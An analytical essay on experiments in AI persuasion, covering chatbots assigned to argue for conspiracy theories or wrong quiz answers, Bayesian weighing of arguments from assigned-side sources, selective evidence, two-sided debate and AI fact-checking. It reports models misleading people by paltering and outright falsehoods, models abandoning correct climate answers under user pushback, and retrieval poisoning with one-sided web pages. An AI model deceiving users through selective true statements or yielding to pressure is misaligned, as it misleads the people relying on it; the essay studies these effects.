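Even when the AI was instructed to be accurate, arguing for conspiracy theories ("bunking") raised belief in them by 4.6 points on average. The AI still made some false claims, but Costello and colleagues think it persuaded people mainly by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

Chemtrails are an easy subject for misleading readers with true statements. A model could write that governments seed clouds from aircraft, that the US Army released a chemical tracer over American cities in the 1950s, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. None of this is evidence that the trails behind airliners control anyone's behaviour, but a reader who doesn't know how condensation trails form could easily think it was.

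The instruction's wording allowed this. It required accurate arguments "even if the conspiracy theory you are ultimately persuading towards did not actually occur". The model had to avoid false statements while trying to create a false belief, and paltering is the obvious way to do both. An instruction never to leave a false impression would rule out paltering, but a model that followed it would have to stop bunking.

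In the January version, the researchers also looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief in these conversations rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points across the three experiments, so effective bunking did not depend on many falsehoods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because accuracy varied by topic. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true facts that look suspicious, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

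Paltering is a problem for any defence that checks claims one at a time. A fact-checker would pass every sentence in the chemtrails example.

### Correcting the false beliefs

The researchers couldn't ethically send people away with beliefs they had just planted. After the second rating, everyone in the bunking group read a notice that the AI might have misled them, then answered questions to show they had understood it. They then talked with a second copy of the model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and went through the false claims in it.

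After the correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. This more than undid the bunking, leaving belief 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started.

The correction told participants that the first conversation was deceptive and gave them evidence against the theory. Learning of the deception is undercutting defeat, so by itself it should return people's belief roughly to its starting level. The evidence against the theory could explain why their belief fell below that level, but the experiments didn't test the two parts separately. Some participants may also have given the answer that seemed expected, because they had just read that the researchers considered the earlier claims false.

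People who heard the false case and then the correction ended up believing the theory more than people who heard only the debunking. The gap was about 6 points in one experiment and nearly 10 in the other. Debunking alone lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. The false case may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been a weaker argument against the theory because it was designed to answer particular errors.

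The order of the conversations also limits what we can conclude from the correction, because the false case always came first. People may have ended up closer to the truth because the true case was better, or because they followed the last case they heard. A group that heard the cases in reverse order would help separate these explanations, but the study had none.

### A quiz with money at stake

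Using a quiz avoids the problem that the false side always argues for a secret plot. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts of near-term events. Of these, 180 people took the quiz alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

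The most accurate quiz takers won £10 bonuses, and human persuaders could earn money by getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Followed advice toward the right answer | Change in accuracy | Followed advice toward the wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
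|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | +12.2 points | 45.7% | −15.1 points |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | +7.8 points | 35.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong one. The reason Claude did better is uncertain, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it expressed more conviction than the humans did.

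The large truth advantage in the percentages of people who followed the advice is misleading, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Most of those who "followed" advice toward the right answer would have chosen it anyway. The change in accuracy relative to people who had no help is a better measure. By that measure, Claude did slightly more harm than good, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raising it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones, although the difference could be chance. In a follow-up experiment, the gap was wider for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which lowered accuracy by 17.5 points and raised it by 8.3.

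These figures err in the opposite direction, making the truth look weaker than it was. If people already get 70% right, a truthful persuader can add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one can take away as many as 70. If hardly anyone moved away from the answer Claude was arguing for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 questions that over 90% of people could answer alone, Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 10.9 when it argued against it.

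So people in the quiz did resist false arguments better than true ones, in the sense that matters to someone about to be persuaded. This is most likely because many already knew the right answer and had grounds for keeping it. That fits the repeated-advice experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), where the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

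Quiz takers also became more resistant to Claude's false arguments as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. But talking with Claude made people more confident without making them more accurate overall. Their average confidence was 78.9%, against 66.5% for people who took the quiz alone. Their accuracy, averaged over true and false advice, was about 69%, slightly below that of people with no help.

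### Which reading fits the results

The first two conspiracy experiments support the reading that AI is equally persuasive for true and false claims unless someone intervenes, at least for people who are unsure, can't check what they hear and face falsehoods they already find plausible. Many real conversations with chatbots meet those conditions. Calling this the default overstates it, though, because the prompt in those experiments expressly allowed lying. None of the GPT-4o experiments tested a prompt that asked the model to persuade people and said nothing about honesty, and most people who use a chatbot haven't asked it to persuade them of anything.

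The symmetry result has a second limit, because Costello and colleagues used the quiz to select people who were unsure. That made a fair comparison possible, but people who know something about a subject are better able to resist false arguments, so a truth advantage was least likely to appear among the people selected. The result therefore shouldn't be extended to people who know a subject well. It gives more support to Alexander's policy in subjects where he is ignorant, which is where he recommends it.

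The least supported idea is that arguing for the truth has an advantage only in producing large changes of mind. It relies on a pattern that the researchers noticed afterwards and that the scale may have exaggerated. True beliefs may also last longer once people adopt them, but the bunking experiments can't test this because the researchers corrected the false beliefs within minutes.

The evidence best supports the view that truth has a clear advantage among unsure people when a developer or user makes the model be honest. The third experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can do this, and a model can also refuse to promote conspiracy theories when asked to, as GPT-5.2 did. The advantage is useful to listeners who know the model is constrained this way. But people who can't see the prompt don't know whether it is, and participants found the bunking model no more biased than the debunking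 model.

An honesty instruction also favours whatever the model treats as true, which may not be true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found signs of a similar effect on 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. They first recorded which answer each of four models gave consistently, then had the models debate each other in front of an AI judge. Models were more persuasive when they defended their usual answer. However, when another AI compared single arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to the arguments models made against their usual answer.

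Both judges were language models, and they may have favoured the debaters' usual answers because developers train models on similar text. If the effect also holds for human listeners, some of the apparent advantage of arguing for the truth comes from arguing for the model's usual answer. That answer is true on a trivia question the model gets right, but where training has left the model mistaken, the advantage would favour the false answer.

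## How much an unrefuted argument should count when its source can argue any side

Averages over thousands of people don't tell one listener how far to move on one claim. Suppose a chatbot argues that a planned housing policy will bring down rents, and you can't find a flaw in the argument. Bayes' theorem gives the right change of mind if you can estimate two probabilities. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 2% is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The rule is then one multiplication:

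> odds after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of coming across an unrefuted argument for the claim if the claim is true, divided by the chance of coming across one if it is false. This ratio doesn't depend on how strong the argument feels.

### From the ratio to a belief

A chatbot that a company has told to defend the housing policy is an assigned-side source. If it has a 90% chance of producing an argument you can't refute, whether or not the policy would work, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. A listener who started out 50% confident that the policy would work should stay at 50%. The strict form of Alexander's policy assumes a ratio of 1, which is also how undercutting defeat is expressed numerically.

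Suppose instead that the chatbot is worse at defending falsehoods. It still succeeds 90% of the time when the claim is true, but only 60% of the time when it is false. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and belief should rise from 50% to 60%.

An argument deserves much more weight when its source picked its own side, even if the text is identical to what the company's chatbot wrote. Suppose nobody told the chatbot what to conclude, and it studies the question, reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and argues for the answer it reached. You then have a 90% chance of hearing a case for the policy if it would work, and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. Assuming you couldn't refute the case either way, hearing it is nine times as likely if the policy would work, so your belief in the policy should rise from 50% to 90%.

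| Source | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% | Belief after, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned a side, equally good at defending truths and falsehoods | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Assigned a side, less good at defending falsehoods | 1.5 | 60% | 3% |
| Picks its own side and is right 90% of the time | 9 | 90% | 16% |

Someone who gives a claim a 2% chance of being true can take into account an argument they can't answer and still hardly change their mind. If the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it multiplies their odds of 1 to 49 by 1.5, which raises the probability to only about 3%. Ten such arguments would raise it to about 54% if their sources go wrong independently of one another, but not if they all come from the same chatbot, because a system that can write one such argument can usually write ten.

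Bayes' theorem takes the person's 2% starting probability as given, so the result is only as reliable as the grounds for that figure.

Finding a flaw should change a listener's mind more than failing to find one. The chatbot that succeeds with 90% of truths and 60% of falsehoods fails with 10% of truths and 40% of falsehoods. That ratio is 0.25, so a failed argument should lower a listener's confidence from 50% to 20%. Before the conversation, the listener has a 75% chance of rising to 60% and a 25% chance of falling to 20%, which average to 50%. Someone who can predict that a conversation will leave them more convinced should already be more convinced, or should plan to discount what they hear.

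### Estimating the ratio in a real conversation

Participants in the chemtrails study seem to have assumed too high a ratio. In the first experiment, the case for a conspiracy theory raised belief from about 55 to about 69, a ratio of roughly 1.8, as if GPT-4o were almost twice as likely to produce such a case for a true theory as for a false one. But GPT-4o argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned, and the two sides changed beliefs about equally, so a ratio near 1 would have been closer. The participants couldn't see the prompt, though, and someone who thinks a chatbot picks its own side is right to change their belief a lot.

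Even a small chance that a chatbot has been secretly assigned a side makes its argument much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has told the chatbot to defend this particular claim, and a 90% chance that it picked its own side and is right 90% of the time. You would then hear a case for the claim 91% of the time if it is true and 19% of the time if it is false. The ratio between these is 4.8, compared with 9 if there were no chance of a hidden assignment, so a listener who starts undecided should end up 83% confident in the claim instead of 90%. With a 50% chance of a hidden assignment, the ratio is only 1.7, and the listener should be 63% confident. The chance that someone has an interest in the claim therefore matters more than how well the chatbot writes about it. Companies have much more reason to influence what a chatbot writes about their products than what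 it writes about medieval pottery.

The ratio also depends on the reader. For a housing economist who can fault 70% of the chatbot's false arguments, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.3, or 3, so an argument she can't fault should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%. The same argument should raise an amateur's confidence from 50% to only 60%. Nobody has measured these rates for individual readers. The nearest figures come from the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, where Claude corrected about 41% of people's wrong answers and turned about 22% of their right answers wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. These were ordinary people, many of whom already knew something about the questions, so the ratio is probably too high for a reader who knows nothing.

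### Four heads out of ten

Even after a reader has confirmed every fact in an argument, the source still matters if it chose which facts to present.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. An advocate for the weighted coin flips it ten times out of your sight, then shows you four of the results, all heads. You know those four are real. Each head is 1.6 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one, so four heads seem to be about 6.6 times as likely (1.6 to the fourth power), which would raise your probability that the coin is weighted from 50% to 87%.

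That would be correct if the advocate had flipped the coin four times and shown you every result. But this advocate flips it ten times and shows you four heads whenever there are at least four. The weighted coin gives at least four heads 99.9% of the time, and the fair coin does so 83% of the time. The true likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, which raises the probability that the coin is weighted to only 55%.

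The four heads are even weaker evidence when they are picked from more flips. In twenty flips, a fair coin also gives at least four heads 99.9% of the time, so the ratio is barely above 1. A language model that has read a large part of what people have written about aircraft, weather and government secrecy has far more than twenty facts to choose from. It can almost certainly find four true and suspicious ones about chemtrails, so they are almost worthless as evidence. Paltering can therefore mislead even a reader who checks every sentence.

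The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) with a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can legally leave things out but cannot lie. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If every true statement is evidence, it seems that an arguer with enough facts to choose from could make you believe anything.

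Yudkowsky answers that you have learned both the fact about the stamp and that a speaker with a particular way of choosing facts chose that one, and you have to take both into account. He also uses a coin, which is biased towards either heads or tails and lands on the favoured side two thirds of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had settled on those three flips beforehand, the report favours a bias towards heads by 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the same report favours a bias towards tails by 16 to 1.

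In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that belief should rise as the arguer makes each point, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because there are evidently no more points to come. Few people get this signal from a chatbot, because a model that can invent evidence can always make another point. Most of the experiments also ended each conversation after a fixed number of messages, so the end didn't indicate how many points the model had left.

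He also warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence by thinking "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it". People who are annoyed by an argument usually already know the subject and their own side's best points. They have no reason to suppose that the other side is hiding further evidence for their view, so they still have to account for the evidence they were shown. Discounting is right for someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side. This is good advice for most partisans, but it assumes that they learned their own side's points from better sources, which a chemtrails believer usually hasn't.

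### When scepticism forces a source to reveal more

The listener in the coin example learns little because the advocate decides what to show. The listener could learn much more by announcing that any hidden flip will count as tails. The advocate would then show every head. If only four heads were shown, the other six flips must have been tails, which favours the fair coin by 37 to 1.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result. In his "persuasion game", a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. The buyer decides how much to buy and suspects that anything withheld is bad. Milgrom showed that when each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

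*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes this "unraveling" among competing sellers. The seller with the best product proves its quality to stand out from the rest. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most the second-best product, so the seller of that product gains by proving its quality too. This continues until the only seller left is the one with the worst product, who has nothing to gain by proving its quality.

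The result bears on Alexander's policy. Milgrom noticed that his game has another stable outcome, in which the buyer decides to ignore the salesman and the salesman therefore gives no useful information. He set it aside because a buyer who receives precise and relevant information has no good reason to ignore it. A listener who discounts everything also ends up with little useful information. One who responds to checkable facts and assumes that whatever is left out is unfavorable gives the source a reason to supply such facts.

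Full disclosure depends on several conditions:

- The source can leave facts out but can't state false ones.
- The source knows the relevant facts, and the listener knows that it does.
- The listener can tell when the source is holding something back.
- Disclosing a fact costs the source nothing, and the listener can take in everything disclosed.
- The listener knows which conclusion the source favours and assumes the worst about whatever is missing.
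- The facts bear on a single measure of quality that everyone wants more of, and the listener knows how widely it can vary.

Most of these conditions don't hold for chatbots. The GPT-4o that argued for conspiracy theories could lie, and often did. When a chatbot doesn't mention a study, readers can't tell whether it is hiding the study or never came across it. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and nobody can verify that statement from a language model. Political questions also rarely have a single measure of quality. A housing policy could lower rents and also reduce building, and people disagree about how to weigh the two.

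Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact reported. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for its three best pieces of evidence can examine the third most closely, because any evidence left out should be no stronger. This doesn't work with the long, unranked lists of claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. It also fails if the model ranks the evidence wrongly or makes some of it up.

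Many people are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Players with information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users hardly ever get such feedback, because nobody tells them later which fact about housing policy the model left out.

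Telling listeners about a source's interests may not be enough either. Dranove and Jin cite work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who argue that people discount advice too little when they learn of an adviser's conflict of interest. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also feel free to exaggerate more.

### The objection that an argument stands apart from its source

Discounting an argument because of who told the chatbot to make it can sound like a fallacy. Whether an argument is valid or sound doesn't depend on who offers it or what prompt produced it.

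Yudkowsky has defended something close to this objection. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If they offer nothing else, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, a listener who understands them has little reason to prefer the geologist, because the geologist's authority mattered only as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener now has those arguments.

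For this to hold, he says, the listener must be able to follow the technical steps, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". He adds that an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and that a listener can't tell what a speaker missed from hearing the evidence the speaker considered. The economist Robin Hanson replied under the essay that people very rarely give full technical cases to audiences who can understand them, and that even when they seem to, the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them.

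Once you have read a chatbot's argument for a claim, whether its prompt assigned it that side becomes relevant to whether the claim is true. Yudkowsky's example of two dice shows why. The result of one die is normally no evidence about the other, but if you know that they add up to 7 and learn that one shows 6, you know that the other shows 1. Similarly, a persuasive case for a claim may exist because the claim is true or because someone ordered the case. If you learn that someone ordered it, the truth of the claim is less necessary to explain why the case exists.

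The objection is right about anything a listener can check completely without help. If a chatbot's case for the housing policy includes a sum, you can redo the sum, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. A proof that survives a perfect check also settles the matter, because a false claim has no valid proof. But real checkers make mistakes, and a source with many attempts can exploit them. Suppose you accept every good proof and wrongly accept one bad proof in a hundred. A single proof is then about 100 times as likely to pass your check if it is good as if it is bad. If a source could draft 12 bad proofs and predict which would pass, much as the reward model in *Levers* predicted which replies would persuade, it would get a bad proof past you about 11% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 9.

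Checking a chatbot's citations protects you from invented evidence but not from selective evidence. You can open a government report and confirm that the chatbot quoted it correctly, but you can't tell from the report how many others the chatbot passed over. Those omissions can matter because further facts can reverse a case built on evidence, though they can never undo a valid proof. If a chatbot reports four heads and hides six tails, every flip it reported is real, but the full set favors tails.

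When a listener takes a chatbot's premises on trust, the chatbot's reliability matters as much as it would for a bare assertion, however well it reasons from those premises. The objection is a good reason not to reject a proof just because an AI wrote it, but it is little help with the arguments in these experiments, which consisted mostly of facts that participants couldn't check.

### Asking the same model for both sides

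One response to selection is to ask the chatbot for the best case for the claim and then the best case against it. The coin example shows how much this can help. Suppose a second advocate looks at the same ten flips, argues that the coin is fair, and shows you four tails whenever there are at least four. If both advocates succeed, there were between four and six heads. A fair coin gives that result 66% of the time and the weighted coin 12% of the time, so the odds are about 5.5 to 1 that the coin is fair. If the advocate for the fair coin can't find four tails, there were at least seven heads, and the odds are about 5 to 1 that the coin is weighted. Four heads from one advocate gave a ratio of only 1.2, whereas adding a second advocate gives you strong evidence one way or the other in nearly every case.

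Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as good as one curious inquirer, because one of them has a motive to mention any given fact. Courts rely on the same idea, and experiments with human judges support it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared two opposed GPT-4o debaters with a single GPT-4o consultant that argued for an assigned side, and concluded that debate helps people assess controversial claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the same conclusion about people.

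Debaters attack each other's points, but a chatbot that argues each side in a separate answer may never respond to the opposing points. A user can partly fix this by giving each case back to the model and asking for a reply.

The greater weakness is that much of the information in the coin example comes from an advocate's failure to make a case, and chatbots seldom fail to make one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* prompted its debaters not to concede. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) had models write opposing stances on questions without a consensus. Other models judged the answers and gave most of them high marks, and the two sides' scores differed by only 1.13 points on average. If a model can write a good case for either side of anything, a reader who gets two good cases learns nothing from that about which side is true.

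You can learn something about yourself as a reader by asking a model to argue both sides, as Alexander did by reading rival cranks. If you find both cases equally convincing, the likelihood ratio for either case alone is close to 1, so you should return to the belief you held before reading them, which may be far from 50%. Someone who gave chemtrails a 2% chance and then read two polished essays has no reason to raise that to 50%. The exercise works better if you tell the model to use only accurate claims and to admit when a case is weak, because the model can then fail to make a strong case, as GPT-4o sometimes did when its prompt required accuracy.

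A case that looks clearly better may still be wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge that preferred arguments against a model's usual answer tended to rate them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A human reader might judge differently, but how well supported a case looks depends partly on how much effort went into generating it.

A model can also treat the two sides unequally in ways that are hard to see. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test in which a judge compares a model's answers on paired left-wing and right-wing topics, looking for subtle differences, including what information each answer leaves out. A user can try a rough version by asking for the same kind of case about a similar policy from the other party. If the model answers one request fully and the other vaguely, its arguments for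 each side of the original question deserve less trust.

The selection may have happened before the model wrote anything. Many chatbots search the web and answer from what they find, so someone who fills the web with accurate but one-sided pages can tilt the cases a chatbot makes for both sides. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examines this kind of attack and tests a defence that first balances the retrieved documents and then tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side equally. A user who asks for both sides is giving much the same instruction, but the instruction alone doesn't change which documents the model gets.

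Two opposing cases from the same model also share its blind spots. If its training left out a body of research, it will be missing from both cases, and the debate will look thorough with no sign of the gap. McKenna worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. Getting the opposing case from another company's model or a library gives some protection, though less than it seems to if both companies trained on much the same text. Many questions also have more than two answers, so someone who asks for the best case for and against rent control may never hear about a third policy that would work better than either.

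## Whether success on expert-settled questions justifies trust on open ones

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers who have used language models against conspiracy theories have also tried them against vaccine hesitancy and climate change denial. Even if AI moves people toward the truth on these topics, that may not justify trusting its arguments on other subjects, including those where nobody can yet confirm the answer.

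Many people may soon face this choice. In 2024, Costello and colleagues suggested that search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with AI summaries, and that AI accounts could reply to misleading posts. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said that debunking bots are coming soon to X and Facebook. Someone who gets a good correction about 5G masts from one of these bots may well ask it about immigration next.

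### Who chose the questions, and who chose the side

Anyone who infers from these experiments that AI can be trusted on open questions overlooks how researchers chose the topics. They picked questions on which experts already agree, because otherwise they couldn't say whether a change of mind was an improvement. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time where experts agree and 60% of the time where they don't. A study limited to the first kind of question would find 98% accuracy whether the model's accuracy on the second kind was 50%, 60% or 90%.

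It also ignores that researchers chose which side the models would argue in the debunking studies. Beliefs moved toward the truth because the researchers had assigned the models the true side, and the models' persuasiveness explains how far those beliefs moved. Experiments like these measure how well a model persuades, which is a different skill from finding out what is true.

Some participants in the 2024 study noticed a version of this problem. Wardle and her co-authors read the published transcripts to see how people had resisted the chatbot, and found several who thought it naive. One told the chatbot that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". This is a weak defence of a conspiracy theory, since what most reliable sources have written about these theories is correct. But it is a reasonable worry about an open question, where the written sources disagree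 or are mostly wrong.

### Conspiracies that really happened

A few participants in the 2024 study named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which the US government misrepresented as it entered the Vietnam War. GPT-4 Turbo was still prompted to argue against them. If it could talk people out of anything, belief in these conspiracies should have fallen too.

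Costello, Pennycook and Rand had the model rate the plausibility of every theory in their second experiment. Only 1.2% of participants had named one that it rated highly plausible, and all of those conspiracies had taken place. Belief in them rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but this estimate is almost uninformative because its plausible range runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

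These numbers come from the analysis before the 2026 correction. The corrected data from Costello and colleagues include a rerun of the comparison and keep 1,346 participants in the second experiment. If the share is still about 1.2%, that is roughly 16 people, split between the debunking and control conversations. The correction may change the figures slightly, but 16 people are too few to give a firm answer.

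The original paper also reports that the effect on true conspiracies differed from the effect on the rest by about 21 points, with a range of 8 to 33. This is hard to reconcile with the wider range for true conspiracies alone, because the difference between a tiny group and a large one can't normally be more certain than the result for the tiny group. The second calculation probably estimated the noise in people's ratings from the whole sample, which makes 16 people look more informative than they are. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* says that the AI "did not change beliefs about true conspiracies", but the study only failed to detect a change, which is a much weaker finding.

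The less extreme theories give slightly better evidence because more people named them. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated least plausible, which 30% of participants had chosen. It fell by only 5.5 points, which could be chance, for the 6% of theories rated just below the top for plausibility. So the model was more persuasive against theories it rated less plausible. But because GPT-4 Turbo did both the rating and the arguing, it might show the same pattern on a subject where its plausibility ratings were wrong.

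A second check is less reassuring, because it suggests that the conversations made people somewhat more doubtful about conspiracies in general, including real ones. In the first experiment, participants also rated three true conspiracies, including the tobacco industry's, that they had not necessarily discussed. The conversations widened the gap between belief in true and false theories by about 1.5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group. If both figures are right, belief in the true conspiracies must have fallen too, by roughly 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two analyses differ slightly in method.

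GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories are better evidence that a model's knowledge can limit which side it will argue. But these refusals depend on the model identifying a claim as false, so they give little protection on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### When nobody assigns a side

To measure whether a model finds the truth, researchers have to ask it a question without telling it what to conclude. Users of X already do this when they ask Grok, the chatbot built into the site, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

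The same paper describes a test of Grok-3 on 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had rated. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) puts Grok's agreement with professionals at about 54%, citing work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. With a sample of 188 posts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the gap between 54% and 58% could be due to sampling error.

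Grok did about as well as a professional fact-checker, which is impressive for a system that answers in seconds, and newer models may do better. But the professionals disagreed with each other on about four ratings in ten, so many of these posts were not expert-settled. When Grok and a fact-checker disagreed about such a post, we can't tell from the figures which of them was wrong. The debunking model's score of 99.2% measured the accuracy of single claims that the model had chosen to make. Judging a claim that somebody else chose is harder, and it is closer to what people need when they bring a chatbot an open question.

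Accuracy also seems to depend on how much text a model had to learn from. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested AI fact-checking in several languages and found it less accurate in underrepresented ones. It warns that tests on English political claims, which make up most of the evidence, may overstate how reliable the models are. In one earlier test on such claims, ChatGPT correctly checked 72% of 12,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Language is only a rough measure of how much people have written about a topic, because a model may know the facts and still read the language badly. The models in the 2025 study also made more errors on claims worded as factual statements than on those worded as opinions, which is a problem for anyone who plans to trust a chatbot's facts and ignore its views.

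Breaking news is the extreme case of an open question. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, presents the experiments on the attempt to assassinate Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk as evidence that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories as they emerge. But Costello and colleagues again chose in advance which side the model would argue, so its success doesn't show that it could have worked out what happened. It also wrongly told some participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

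A user may push a model toward one side even when the prompt doesn't assign one. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026. Researchers asked fifteen models factual questions about the climate and, once a model answered correctly, repeatedly disagreed with it. All fifteen eventually adopted some of the user's mistaken views, though they did not necessarily give up every correct answer. Rand raised the same concern in his interview, saying that commercial chatbots mostly give good information about conspiracy theories but are also meant to produce answers that users like.

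A user who has pushed a model into an error about climate science can still find the right answer in a textbook. If the same user pushes a model toward a particular view of rent control, they may take its agreement as independent support for what they already thought.

### The case for giving some credit anyway

The best defence of the inference compares a model to a measuring instrument. If a thermometer reads correctly in ice water and in boiling water, we trust it at 60 degrees without checking it against a second one. Similarly, we give a mechanic who was right about the brakes the benefit of the doubt about the gearbox.

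Language models' success on vaccines must also raise trust in them on taxation at least a little. If they had been hopeless on vaccines, people would rightly trust them less on taxation, and a result can lower trust only if the opposite result would raise it.

How much success on expert-settled questions should raise trust on open ones depends on whether the same process produces the answers to both. A thermometer that is accurate at 0 and 100 degrees can be trusted at 60 because its liquid expands in much the same way there. A language model may succeed on settled questions because it is good at weighing evidence or because it is good at repeating what experts have written. Either ability would make it right nearly every time on these questions, so no number of correct answers about vaccines will show which it has. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close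 to 1.

A model that weighs evidence well and one that only repeats experts would both do well on settled questions, but they would perform differently on open ones. Suppose the first would be right about 90% of yes-or-no open questions and the second about half, because it would have no expert answer to repeat. Someone who thinks the model is equally likely to be either kind should expect it to be right 70% of the time on open questions. A thousand more successful conversations about the moon landing shouldn't change that estimate, because both kinds of model would succeed in them. The successes justify more trust only by ruling out a third possibility, that the model is bad at everything.

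A much better test would use questions that were open when the model answered them and were settled later, such as forecasts or the results of experiments not yet published. A model that did well on those without being told which side to take couldn't have done it by repeating a consensus, because there was none.

The model also has to be working under similar conditions. A company's chatbot may run the same model as a debunking study but with different instructions, and Rand warns that those instructions may not require it to be accurate or neutral. Feedback matters too, because someone can notice a model's mistake about vaccines and its developer can correct it, while mistakes on open questions can go uncorrected for years.

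### The moon landing and the top rate of tax

Suppose someone believes that NASA staged the 1969 moon landing, and a chatbot argues that the landing was real. The chatbot mentions the reflectors the astronauts left behind, which observatories still use to measure the distance to the moon with lasers. It also mentions the rocks they brought back, which geologists in many countries have studied, and later photographs of the landing sites from orbit. Whether the landing took place is a question of fact, and all of this evidence bears on it. Other people have checked each piece, including some who would have been glad to expose a fraud. A listener who accepts the argument is mostly relying on those checks, so it hardly matters that a chatbot passed the evidence on.

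Suppose the chatbot argues that justice requires a top income tax rate of 50%. Part of its case depends on facts, such as how much money the higher rate would raise and how many high earners would work less or move abroad. Economists have studied these questions and agree about some of them. The rest concerns how much inequality is acceptable and how strong a claim people have to what they earn. Two people could accept every factual claim and still disagree about the rate, because one thinks need matters most and the other thinks effort does.

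A good record on settled questions supports only part of this argument. If the case relies on five factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. If the chatbot's record justifies raising each figure to 99%, the chance that all five are right rises to about 95%. But the record doesn't strengthen the premise about fairness. It also can't show that the chatbot picked the five facts that matter most, because which facts matter depends partly on that premise.

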